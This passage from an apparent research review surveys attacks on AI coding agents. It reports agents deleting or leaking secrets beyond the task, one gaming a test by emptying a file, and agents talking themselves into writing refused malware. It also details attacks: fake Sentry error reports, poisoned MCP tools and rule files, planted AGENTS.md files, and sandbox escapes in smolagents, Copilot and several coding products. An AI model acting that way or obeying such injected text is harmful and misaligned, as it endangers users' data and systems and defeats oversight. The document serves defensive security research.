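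Some of the false remedies looked more natural than others. Installing a package is a common way to fix a failing test, whereas changing an invoice's recipient is a strange response to a timeout. The placement and rewording experiments both suggest that agents are more likely to follow a plausible remedy. But in Fu and colleagues' main experiment, agents also sent a private key to the backend in 98% of trials, which is not a normal step in any repair.

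Finally, Retinraj's agents could always finish the task honestly by checking the status and retrying. In the backend attacks, the error text ruled out repairing the backend's code and presented the harmful action as the only way to proceed. An agent that sees no other option may be more likely to obey, which would also help explain why Codex ignored a fake search error when it could search by other means.

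Newer models and clearer authorisation probably explain most of the gap, and the type of tools probably explains the least. This ranking is tentative because the studies being compared differ in several ways at once.

### An experiment that could settle it

The easiest first step would be to swap the models. Researchers could run Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini on the invoice tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna against the malicious backend. If the older models followed the injected instructions in both settings and the newer ones in neither, the choice of models would explain the gap in results. If the newer models also followed the backend's instructions, the task or the message would have to matter. The older models could also provide the positive control that Retinraj lacked.

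A full experiment would vary four factors within one application and runtime: the model (older or newer), the authorisation (an open-ended task or one that lists the permitted actions), the tools (a shell or structured tools) and the remedy (one that fits the failure or one that does not). The harmful action would stay the same, so the structured tools would have to be able to perform it. The agent would always have an honest way to finish, which limits the number of combinations. The four factors give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. With 100 episodes each, the total would be 1,600, about half as many as Fu and colleagues ran. A combination with no successes would have an upper limit of 3.0% on its success rate.

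The 100 episodes should use many different messages instead of repeating a few. If older models with a shell, an open-ended task and a remedy that fits the error did not often obey the injected instructions, the next experiment would vary whether the models have an honest way to finish the task, which the backend attacks appeared to rule out. Recording the actions models propose separately from the effects of those actions would show whether structured tools change what the models try to do or only what they succeed in doing.

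## Tests of whether models write and run dangerous code

A model can give its program an unnecessary power simply by choosing a short or familiar method. Suppose a user asks an agent to add up a spreadsheet column in which some cells contain sums, such as "12 * 4", instead of plain numbers. The program has to turn that text into a number, and Python offers a quick way to do it:

```python
cell = "12 * 4"
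value = eval(cell)   # gives 48
```

The `eval` function runs text as Python code. Here it returns 48, as the user wanted, but it would also run any other Python expression in the cell. Anyone who can edit the spreadsheet can therefore run code with the program's permissions. A slightly longer program that accepted only digits and arithmetic signs would do the same calculation without this risk.

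Importing a system module has a similar effect. A program that measures a folder's size might import a module that passes commands to the operating system, and that module can also start any other program on the machine. An injected request can lead to the same import, for example if an attacker uses an error message to claim that the program must install a missing package before it can continue.

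A program can also build a shell command from a tool's output. The shell treats certain characters as the end of one command and the start of another. If a tool returns a file name containing such characters and the program pastes it into a command unchecked, the shell may run part of the name as a second command. The model may never see the name, in which case it can't refuse to run the command.

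A program can exhaust memory without special privileges. One that compares every pair among a million records and keeps the results must store about 500 billion of them, or 4 terabytes at 8 bytes each. A model could write such a program by mistake, and an attacker could suggest it as a more thorough method.

### Requests for harm, induced harm and overreach

Tests of dangerous code mix three situations. A user may ask for a harmful program, an outsider may plant the request in something the agent reads, or the model may go too far on an innocent task. Only the last two count as unsafe capability synthesis, in which code gains a capability the task did not call for. The first does not count because a user who asks for spyware has made spying part of the task. Tests of such user requests still matter here because they show how an agent can end up complying with a request it would otherwise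 refuse, and it might do so in the same way when the request comes from an attacker.

Much of this work builds on RedCode, a benchmark that Guo and colleagues published in 2024. Its 25 scenarios of risky code range from raising a program's privileges to corrupting a file system. Guo and colleagues found that models resisted harmful requests better on their own than inside a coding agent.

### How an agent loses a refusal

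Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined that difference in *Breaking the Code* with JAWS-Bench, a benchmark of requests to coding agents for malicious programs such as spyware, phishing tools and viruses. In one setting, the agent receives 182 written requests and starts each in an empty folder. In the others, it must fill in the missing part of a malicious program. The program is a single file in 100 of these tasks and several files in 180. The researchers ran seven models, mainly in an open-source agent called OpenHands. A model judged whether each result was harmful, and a separate agent tried to run it. The table gives the averages across the seven models.

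| Starting point | Harmful code | Harmful code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Written request only | 57.8% | 27.2% |
| One incomplete file | 71.2% | 4.3% |
| Several files, one incomplete | 74.1% | 31.3% |

Some of the more cautious models produced harmful code much more often when the request included existing code, probably because it looked like ordinary code completion. GPT-4.1 produced harmful code for 32.0% of the written requests but for 88.0% of the single-file tasks. Very little of the single-file code ran, partly because the agents often failed to insert the missing part correctly.

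Saha and colleagues also sent the written requests that openly named the harm to the same models without an agent. They report that the agent multiplied the attack success rate by 1.6 on average, which is the mean of seven ratios ranging from 0.44 for GPT-4.1 to 2.33 for Qwen3-235B. The mean success rate rose from 31.4% to 44.8%, a factor of 1.4. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 34.1% to 15.0% because its agent often asked for clarification, and the automated test had nobody to answer.

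The agents' logs show how the model went from refusing a task to completing it. When the model refused, the runtime automatically sent it an open-ended prompt to continue, whereas in a chat a refusal stands unless the user tries again. The model then began to plan, and often recast the task as writing an educational or demonstration version. It extended that version with each later tool call until it had a complete program.

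Repetition alone could lead a model to comply with a request it usually refuses. If a model refuses with probability r each time the runtime prompts it, and each decision is independent, it refuses n times in a row with probability rⁿ. For r = 0.9 and n = 5, that is 59%. Real decisions are not independent, because the model can see what it wrote before. In the logs, a partial program seems to encourage the model to finish the job. A regeneration loop repeats this encouragement, since each failure leads the model to write a better program. An injected instruction that a model ignores at first might succeed later for the same reason, but Saha and colleagues tested only requests from users.

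They also tried adding an instruction to check the request and the files for possible harm before starting work. On the tasks with several files, the instruction reduced the share of requests the agent accepted by roughly 19 to 43 percentage points for four models but made almost no difference for Qwen3-235B.

### Requests that use up resources

Chua (2025), in *Running in CIRCLE?*, tested seven OpenAI and Google models with requests for programs that use a lot of processor time, memory or disk space. The programs ran in hosted code interpreters on the companies' own servers. The benchmark has 60 direct requests and 1,200 indirect ones, in which the user disguises the purpose of the request. The indirect requests combine 60 tasks with 20 cover stories, such as calibrating a test system. They differ from indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants the instructions.

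The models rarely refused requests, with refusal rates from 0.5% for GPT-4.1 to 7.1% for o4-mini, which also completed the most requests (70.2%). Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview ran out of time on 65.1% of requests.

These figures are a poor measure of danger. A completed request finished within the provider's limits, and a timeout may mean that a limit worked. Google, for example, documents a 30-second limit. One of the direct requests asks the program to encode and decode a small array for 90 to 150 seconds, which wastes some computing time but gives a model little reason to refuse.

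Chua also reports that 29.3% of indirect requests timed out, compared with 6.7% of direct ones. Those rates appear to come from Gemini 2.0 Flash alone, so they are not evidence that a cover story makes models in general time out more often.

### Architecture against model alignment

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) tried to separate the effect of a model's training from that of the software around it. It reused RedCode's 25 scenarios. One of them involves evaluating untrusted text as code, a threat that Felendler and colleagues had described but not demonstrated. The paper tested six models on two code interpreters. OpenInterpreter gives the model direct, unfiltered access to the computer's terminal. OpenCodeInterpreter scans each program for forbidden constructs, runs it in a sandbox and cleans the output. Five of the models ran on one interpreter each, and GPT-3.5 Turbo ran on both.

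Ba and colleagues used four attack methods. Direct injection puts the harmful request in the user's message. Memory poisoning adds an invented conversation in which the assistant obeyed such requests and received praise. A backdoor is a rule in the system prompt that instructs the model to carry out the attack when a certain trigger appears. Indirect injection tampers with the model's code or with the results of running it. The researchers tested each model 750 times with each method and checked the computer afterwards for actual changes. The table gives attack success rates in percent when the attacker's request was in plain English.

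| Interpreter | Model | Memory poisoning | Indirect injection | Direct injection | Backdoor | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87.1 | 69.6 | 67.5 | 28.5 | 63.2 |
| Unfiltered | GPT-4o | 79.1 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 59.3 | 69.3 |
| Unfiltered | GPT-5-mini | 63.6 | 58.3 | 56.3 | 13.7 | 48.0 |
| Filtered | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.9 | 72.4 | 62.0 | 38.0 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | CodeLlama 13B | 74.0 | 78.8 | 55.3 | 2.4 | 52.6 |
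| Filtered | CodeLlama 7B | 75.2 | 75.7 | 54.3 | 0.4 | 51.4 |
| Filtered | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 67.5 | 79.1 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 49.3 |

Ba and colleagues conclude that architecture and alignment together determine how secure an agent is. In their data, the choice of model had the larger effect. Moving GPT-3.5 Turbo to the filtered interpreter lowered its overall rate by only 3.2 points, because it did much better on memory poisoning but worse on backdoors and indirect injection. On the unfiltered interpreter, GPT-5-mini's overall rate was 21.3 points lower than GPT-4o's. GPT-5-mini rejected 22.5% of the attacks, compared with 5.7% for GPT-4o and 1.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

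Ba and colleagues also argue that small models trained for an interpreter are safer on it than a general model. CodeLlama 7B did have a lower overall rate than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same interpreter, but only because it almost never activated the backdoor, which they attribute to its inability to follow the backdoor's logic. Across the other three attacks, CodeLlama 7B averaged 68.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 67.1%.

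The column for indirect injection combines two tests. On the filtered interpreter, the researchers replaced the model's program with the attacker's code, so the model had no opportunity to refuse. Those rates measure only how much harmful code got past the filter and the sandbox. On the unfiltered interpreter, they put the attacker's request in a program's output, and the model had to write the harmful code itself in its next step. This second attack is close to exception-mediated code injection and succeeded in 58.3% to 69.6% of trials. However, some scenarios are mild, such as listing the files in an application's folder, and all three models are now old.

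Across all four attacks, requests that described the program step by step in English succeeded in 62.5% of trials, compared with 55.6% for plain requests and 48.4% for requests containing ready-made code. Ba and colleagues suggest that a model given code tends to reproduce it, so the scan recognises it, whereas a model given a description may write an equivalent program that the scan misses. The agents blocked openly destructive commands more reliably than they protected sensitive files, since reading a file looks like ordinary work.

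### A maze game that ends in a download

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, tested attacks in which an outsider tries to make a coding agent do harm that the user does not want. The user asks the agent to write a maze game. If the attack succeeds, the agent also issues a command to download a script from the internet and run it, which the game does not require.

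The attacker controls the description and results of one MCP tool connected to the agent. In the description, the attacker claims that the agent must call the tool before doing any other work. When the agent calls it, the tool returns the attacker's command, presented as the next step in setting up the project. Xie and colleagues first recovered parts of each product's hidden instructions so they could refer to its command tool by name and imitate its format.

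They tested six products, each with several models, and ran up to ten attempts per combination. On the older versions, the attack succeeded in 20% to 100% of attempts, depending on the combination. When they put the same content in the tool's description alone, the attack failed every time on 18 of the 25 combinations, so the tool's result contributed much of the attack's strength. Like an error message, a tool's result arrives at the end of the model's input, just before the model chooses its next action.

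In a later revision, Xie and colleagues tested newer versions of five of the products. The table shows the success rates of the two-part attack on four of them.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, older version | 100% | – | – | – |
| Cline, newer version | 100% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Windsurf, older version | 90% | – | – | – |
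| Windsurf, newer version | 100% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Cursor, older version | 100% | – | – | – |
| Cursor, newer version | 20% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Code, older version | 70% | – | – | – |
| Claude Code, newer version | 0% | 0% | – | – |

The newer versions of Cursor and Claude Code at first show the model only the names of external tools, so the false claim in the description does not reach it. Xie and colleagues call this change the decisive defence and write that products without it remain exposed whichever model they use. Their results support the first claim only in part and contradict the second. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack's success rate fell sharply on both redesigned products. But with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, the attack never worked on Cline or Windsurf, which had no such redesign. Those four combinations cover at most 40 attempts. If the attempts are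 independent, 40 failures put the upper 95% limit on the success rate at 7.2%.

Hiding descriptions also does not remove the tool's results, so a malicious tool that the user had a genuine reason to call could still return the attacker's instruction.

In one attack on the older Claude Code, a smaller model inspected the command and correctly flagged it as an injection. The runtime passed this warning to the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which treated it as a false alarm and ran the command. The warning could not block the command, so the final decision was left to the main model, which the attacker had already misled.

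### Attacks through coding rules

Files can carry similar instructions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, planted 314 of them in rule files, which developers often download to tell a coding agent how to write and organise code. They based the instructions on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that real attackers use. Both products in the study, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, could run commands without the user's approval.

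The success rate ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 84.1% for Cursor choosing its own model on one project. Most instructions described a goal, such as creating a new user account, and the agent worked out the command itself. In Cursor, commands for exploring the system succeeded in 91.1% of cases, those for obtaining passwords and keys in 68.2%, and those for sending data out in 55.6%.

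Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a relevant command, even if it did not finish the job. A manual check found that the agent did finish in 89.6% of the successes. A more serious limitation is that rule files exist to give the agent instructions, so it has more reason to obey them than text in a tool result. Cursor carried out anywhere from none to 19 of a subset of 20 instructions, depending on how the file introduced and justified them. Changing the user's request made little difference.

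### Developers' results for current models

AI companies report much lower success rates for attacks on their newer models in coding. They publish these figures in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successful injections in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. With a graphical interface and no safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

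Digital Applied (2026) gives figures from the June card for Claude Fable 5. An attacker who could adjust the attack and had 200 attempts per scenario succeeded in 0.41% of coding cases, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's rate is higher than that of the older Opus 4.6, probably because the test was harder. If 0.41% is the chance per attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. Assuming independence probably overstates the risk, however. At a 17.8% chance per attempt, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 independent attempts, but the rate for Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface was 78.6%.

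The June card describes only modest changes in overall safety. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. It also had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark.

A model's resistance to injection and its refusal of harmful requests can develop differently. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model resists injection clearly better than Sonnet 4.6. In Claude Code, Sonnet 5 also refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably, but it turned down more legitimate ones.

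### Overreach on innocent tasks

The tests with harmful or injected requests do not measure how often an agent in code-execution mode unnecessarily imports a system module or evaluates text as code. Researchers could measure this easily by giving such an agent ordinary tasks and recording what its programs import and call. The closest evidence comes from coding agents that already have a shell, where overreach means using the shell for something the user did not authorise.

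Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents they tested deleted the passwords. Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if the request does not authorise it and it either changes something or reads from any of a list of sensitive places.

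The benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, covering four products and six models. In Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which acted without asking, between 5.4% and 27.7% of runs included an overeager action, depending on the product and model. In OpenHands, which stopped to ask before continuing, the range was 0.2% to 4.5%. The product mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products.

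The score doesn't measure whether the agent finished the task, so part of OpenHands' advantage could come from runs that stopped early. The questions OpenHands asks also protect the user only if a person answers them. When Saha and colleagues ran OpenHands with automatic prompts to continue, it wrote programs that the model had first refused to write.

Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code never overreached in a set of matched scenarios when the request clearly stated what it was allowed to do, but overreached in 17.1% of them when they removed only that statement. This supports the explanation that clearer authorisation helped Retinraj's agents resist false advice. The scenarios do not represent everyday work, because each contains a trap and the researchers kept only those in which a scripted reckless agent fell into more traps than a cautious one.

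*SNARE* (2026) reports overeager behaviour on 19.51% of harmless tasks, based on 10,000 runs with four agents and five models. In one example, the user asked only to move an old database to a new format, and all four agent-model pairs leaked the passwords of a live system. The study generated its scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so the 19.51% figure is not the rate in everyday use.

The newest models also cause harm this way. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent has to write a script that appends one file to another and numbers the lines. Running the script again must not add the same text twice. One agent met this condition by emptying the second file. It passed the task's test, but the user lost the file's contents.

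To build the benchmark, Chen and colleagues took 200 shell-scripting tasks and had a model reword them slightly, either leaving something unclear or giving the agent more discretion. The same model wrote a program to detect one particular harm. If a weaker agent completed the reworded task and caused that harm, the task became a candidate. Otherwise the model tried again, up to five times. From 1,046 candidates, Chen and colleagues kept the 150 that two models rated highest for quality, then tested four stronger models on them.

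| Model | Completed the task | Completed it and caused the harm | Completed it without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

The average of 58.2% does not measure how often these models cause harm in normal use, because every task had already led a weaker agent to cause harm. On the first rewording, the weaker agents completed the task and caused the harm in only 16.1% or 21.1% of cases, depending on which model wrote the rewording, and even those rewordings were meant to produce harm. The comparison shows that situations that lead weaker models to cause harm often lead stronger ones to do so too.

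Some of the tasks may be unfair. Three people reviewed a sample of 25 tasks, and a majority judged 84% of them to be realistic requests with a correct test for a harm that the user would not expect. If 16% of the whole benchmark were invalid and those tasks always counted as harmful, the average for the valid tasks would still be about 50%. The tests could also miss some harm, since each checks for only one kind and inspects only the final state of the sandbox. They would not detect a program that loosened a file's permissions, used the access and then restored the original permissions.

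## Flaws and attacks found in deployed products

Security researchers have found similar weaknesses in products already in use. In some cases, an agent obeyed a false error report. In others, a filter failed to contain a program that the model had written, or an agent wrote a file that another program later acted on. Many of these flaws have CVE numbers, which identify them in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Most of the reports come from security companies, some of which sell protection against the attacks they describe.

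### False error reports sent through Sentry

Developers use a service called Sentry to collect error reports from their applications. When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, code in the page sends Sentry a report, and a developer can later ask a coding agent to read the reports and fix the bugs. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack it calls "agentjacking", in which an outsider can use this arrangement to run code on the developer's computer.

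The attacker starts with a key called a DSN (Data Source Name), which a web page needs to send error reports to Sentry. The key lets its holder send reports but not read them. Sentry treats it as public because every visitor's browser receives it with the page. Anyone who copies the key can report an error that never happened. The sender controls almost everything in that report, including the message, the tags and the record of where the program failed, according to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*.

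The attacker formats the false report in Markdown so that part of it appears to the agent as a "Resolution" section that looks the same as Sentry's own advice. When a developer asks the agent to fix the unresolved issues in Sentry, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server, treats the "resolution" as a step in the repair, and runs the command it contains.

In Tenet Security's test, that command downloaded a package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, and ran it with the developer's permissions. A malicious package could use those permissions to steal cloud keys or copy private code. An attacker would not need to break into the company or steal a password first.

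Shah's LogJack benchmark tested much the same route with simulated cloud logs. In both cases, the error describes a failure in the developer's application, and the agent reads it as the result of a successful tool call. Exception-mediated code injection in the regeneration loop differs slightly because the agent's own program has failed. In all three attacks, the agent turns error text into something the computer executes, but a limit on retries would not help against the first two because reading the error once is enough.

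Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that the attack succeeded in about 85% of tests across several popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Muncaster names the products but not the models they ran, and does not give the number of trials or a separate rate for each agent. Some agents ran the command even after being told to ignore untrusted data, which fits the weak effect of the general warning that Fu and colleagues tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

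The 85% rate is harder to reconcile with Patel and Pai's test, in which Codex running GPT-5.5 rejected every fake error. The user's request may explain part of the difference. Patel and Pai's agent was searching code when it received an error with instructions to email data to a stranger. Fixing Sentry issues, by contrast, requires an agent to follow up on error reports, and installing a diagnostic package could be a reasonable way to do so.

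### How many organisations were at risk

Tenet Security found 2,388 organisations whose Sentry keys would let an attacker send a false report. HEAL Security adds that 71 of them appear in the Tranco list of the million most popular websites. These figures do not measure how many of those organisations had connected an agent to Sentry, or how often anyone asked such an agent to fix errors.

Tenet Security also tested the attack on real organisations. It reports that more than 100 agents acted on its false errors, at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to individual developers. Hackread's *Agentjacking* instead reports more than 100 organisations, which is a different count because one company may run several agents.

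According to HEAL Security, the test package looked for secrets in the computer's environment variables, checked the sizes of configuration files for cloud services, and examined the network connections. It then sent Tenet Security's server a description of what was exposed and labelled the traffic as a security scan. Neither Hackread nor HEAL Security mentions whether the organisations had agreed to this. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes the testing as "successfully compromising" several Fortune 500 companies, which is accurate in that an outsider's code ran on their machines, though the outsider was a researcher.

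The 85% is probably the share of tests in which an agent read the false report and followed its instructions. It cannot be the share of exposed organisations whose agents ran the code, because that was about 4% (100 of 2,388). To estimate the risk to a typical Sentry customer, a researcher would also need to know how many customers use such an agent and how often it reads new reports.

Tenet Security has a commercial interest in its report's conclusion that the agent's runtime is the only place left to catch the attack. OECD's *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026) records that the company raised $6 million to launch a product that predicts and blocks harmful actions by agents, which would work in the runtime. This interest does not make the findings wrong. The route through Sentry is easy to follow from the service's public design, but the success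 rate depends on tests that the company designed and ran.

### Sentry's response

Tenet Security reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026, six days before publishing. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, which it called "technically not defensible", according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Sentry did add a filter that blocks one specific piece of text from the test. HEAL Security reports that Sentry also suggested putting protection on the model's side, in software between the agent and its tools.

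Sentry has a good argument about the reports themselves. A crash report from a browser comes from a stranger's computer by design, and Sentry has no reliable way to check that the crash happened. If Sentry required a secret key, the page would have to give it to every visitor, so the key would no longer be secret. The filter does little to change this, because an attacker can write a different message.

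The argument is weaker when applied to the disguise, because Sentry controls how its MCP server presents a report. It could separate the sender's words from its own advice and stop the sender's Markdown from imitating its layout. An agent might still obey the text, but it would have accurate information about who wrote it. The companies that build the agents share responsibility, since they let agents run commands prompted by text from an outside service without asking the developer. The same problem could arise with any tool that returns messages from the public, such as a support ticket system.

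### Filters inside the programming language

Other flaws concern what happens after the model writes a harmful program. A framework that runs model-written Python can try to contain it with a filter inside the language. The filter inspects each operation and allows only approved modules and functions. This adds little overhead because the program runs on the same machine and needs no separate environment.

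Hugging Face's smolagents library includes a filter of this kind, a restricted Python interpreter called LocalPythonExecutor that replaces the standard one. Hugging Face describes it as a first layer of security, offers stronger measures that take more work to set up, and warns that "no solution will be 100% safe".

Researchers have bypassed Hugging Face's restricted interpreter more than once. NIST's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in version 1.14.0. The interpreter checked programs before and during execution, but an attacker could use the approved modules and functions to run any code on the host computer. The company fixed the flaw in version 1.17.0.

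A second escape still worked after that repair. Natan Nehorai of the software security company JFrog found that the interpreter did not fully check Python's "dunder" attributes, whose names begin and end with two underscores. Many of them give programs access to an object's internal details. JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) lists every version before 1.21.0 as vulnerable and rates the flaw's severity 7.6 out of 10.

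Later fixes did not end the problems. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* lists a flaw in version 1.24.0 that lets an attacker make the host computer send web requests of the attacker's choosing, which can reach internal services closed to the public. According to the advisory, a working exploit is public and the vendor did not reply when contacted. In another entry, the component that runs programs on a remote machine rebuilt Python objects from untrusted data, which let an attacker run code on the computer where smolagents was installed. Running programs remotely therefore did not remove the danger, because an attacker could use the data exchanged with the remote machine to attack that computer.

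### Why blocking names tends to fail

Python is a dynamic language, which means that a program can decide while it is running which functions to use and can even construct their names. This harmless example converts a word to capital letters:

```python
word = "agent"
method = "up" + "per"
print(getattr(word, method)())   # prints AGENT
```

Normally the program would call `upper` by name. Here that name never appears in the code, so a filter that searched for it would find nothing. The filter could block `getattr`, the function that looks up the method, but Python has other ways to do the same thing, and many legitimate programs use them.

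Python objects are also linked to one another, so a program can go from an ordinary value to its type, then to related types, and eventually to functions that another part of the software has loaded. It may reach a dangerous function without importing anything. The incomplete check Nehorai found concerned the kind of attributes that link objects like this.

Most modules use other modules and often keep references to them, so a framework that approves a module for arithmetic or text may also give the program access to whatever that module has loaded. The framework's developers then have to review the module's contents as well as its purpose, and repeat the review whenever it changes. JavaScript has many of the same features, so developers of JavaScript filters have a similar task.

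An attacker needs only one route that the defender missed. Because the filter and the program share a process, a program that gets past the filter has all the permissions of the agent software itself. Isolating the program through the operating system or on a separate machine does not depend on recognising names, although it has its own weaknesses.

To exploit a faulty filter, an outside attacker must first use a prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious program, as JFrog notes. The smolagents flaws therefore show what could happen after a model obeys an injected instruction, but they are not evidence that it will obey.

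### A document that took over a Copilot session

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, also runs Python that its model writes, for example to analyse a spreadsheet or make a chart. It runs the code in a container, an isolated environment that in this case has no network access, rather than relying on a filter alone. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Rubrik got past both the assistant's safety checks and the container.

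The attack starts when a user asks Copilot about a document that contains hidden instructions. Copilot normally refuses to run code that appears to explore its environment. Lahav got around this by disguising the code as data for a routine computing task. Copilot then wrote a program that unpacked the data and executed it. In rare cases, Copilot examined the data first and refused to run it.

This attack implements class P5.1 of Felendler and colleagues' threat model. A reviewer who judged the program by its apparent purpose would have seen an ordinary task.

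The Rubrik researchers then gained full administrative rights inside the container and escaped to its host machine. They set up a channel that let an attacker send prompts to the victim's Copilot, read the full answers and decide what to ask next. Copilot could read the victim's Microsoft 365 data, so the attacker could ask for it in plain language. The flaw is CVE-2026-32193, with a severity score of 8.8.

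Lahav calls this "remote prompt execution" and presents it as the first documented case. Reprompt, an earlier attack by the security company Varonis, had already used Copilot's permitted internet access to send it a series of instructions, each depending on its previous answer. Lahav acknowledges that the two attacks are closely related. The main difference is that the Rubrik attack created its own connection by breaking out of an environment that was supposed to have none.

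### Files that a trusted program acts on

A program can also affect the rest of the computer without breaking out of its sandbox. Coding agents usually have permission to edit the files in a project folder, while the sandbox protects everything outside it. But programs running outside the sandbox on the developer's computer read those files too. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, published in July 2026 by Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel of Pillar Security, describes seven ways around the boundaries of four coding products.

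In one attack on Cursor, the agent replaced a Python project's interpreter with its own program. The project kept its interpreter in a virtual environment, a folder the agent was allowed to edit because it was part of the project. A Cursor extension, which looks for Python interpreters and runs them to learn about them, then ran the agent's program outside the sandbox.

The table lists the seven findings and their outcomes as Cohen and colleagues report them. Antigravity is Google's development environment for agents.

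| Product | What the agent did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Changed the project's Python interpreter, which an extension then ran | Fixed |
| Cursor | Put Git settings in a folder with an unexpected name, so the sandbox's rules missed them | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Wrote a hook, a command that the product runs automatically at a certain point | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | Wrote a task file that the editor later ran | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
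| Antigravity | Used macOS features missing from the sandbox's list of forbidden operations | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Codex | Ran a Git command that the product had approved by name, with arguments that made it unsafe | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Sent requests to Docker, a program with wider permissions that runs containers | Fixed |

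Cohen and colleagues write that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted component would later use. The first four findings in the table, as described, clearly fit this pattern. The other three relied on an incomplete list of forbidden operations, an approval rule that checked only a command's name, and a powerful program that the agent could contact directly. These three need different repairs, since protecting configuration files would not have stopped the agent from contacting Docker.

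The incomplete list failed for much the same reason as the filters in smolagents. An operating system has a great many operations, and the sandbox allowed every one that nobody had thought to forbid. The Git command shows a related problem with lists of approved actions. It normally displays information, but its arguments and settings can make it write files or start other programs, so you can't tell from its name alone whether it is safe.

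Claude Code had a similar flaw involving a trusted file. According to Vulners' entry for CVE-2026-25725, versions before 2.1.2 did not protect one of Claude Code's settings files if the file was missing at startup. Its folder was writable, so a program in the sandbox could create the file and change how Claude Code behaved.

The trusted-file route fits the broad sense of unsafe capability synthesis because the agent has permission to write the file and the other program has permission to run it. A record of the agent's actions would show an edit to a project file, and the harmful command would appear later under a different program's name.

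### Google's case for a lower severity

Google classified both Antigravity findings as valid security vulnerabilities and praised the quality of the reports, but lowered their severity because it considered them difficult to exploit. It said an attack using the macOS features would require the attacker to deceive the user, or the user to trust a repository that contained an indirect prompt injection. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* contrasts Google's response with the patches that followed the other findings.

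Google's point has some merit, because the escapes start with an agent that is already doing what the attacker wants. That happened in nearly every trial of Fu and colleagues' main experiment but in none of Retinraj's trials. If injections rarely succeed against a particular agent, escapes that depend on them will also be rare.

This is a better argument about how common attacks will be than about how serious the flaw is. A sandbox exists to limit the damage when the model makes a mistake or follows a malicious instruction, so it adds little if its maker assumes the model will do neither. Developers also routinely open other people's repositories, so trusting one that contains hidden instructions is not an unusual mistake.

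### Demonstrations and attacks on real victims

Most of these cases, including the smolagents escapes, the Pillar findings and the Copilot attack, are demonstrations by researchers. The official record for the JFrog flaw, MITRE's *Sandbox escape in smolagents Local Python execution environment via dunder attributes* (2025), listed exploitation as "none". That assessment dates from 3 September 2025, the day JFrog published its advisory, so it gives little information about what attackers did afterwards.

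eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers another demonstration, in which Mozilla's 0DIN security programme used a repository that looked clean to attack Claude Code. The risks included stolen credentials and a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker send commands to the victim's computer.

The agentjacking tests were closer to a real attack because Tenet Security's package ran on other organisations' machines. The route worked outside a laboratory, with the permissions and settings those organisations used. However, the package reported back to researchers, and nothing was stolen.

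A case from October 2026 probably involved a real attacker. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes how the company Forever Security found a planted AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents read files with this name for instructions, and this one contained instructions to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, and it could not determine how the file had reached the computer. In its own tests, similar files took control of Codex and Claude Code.

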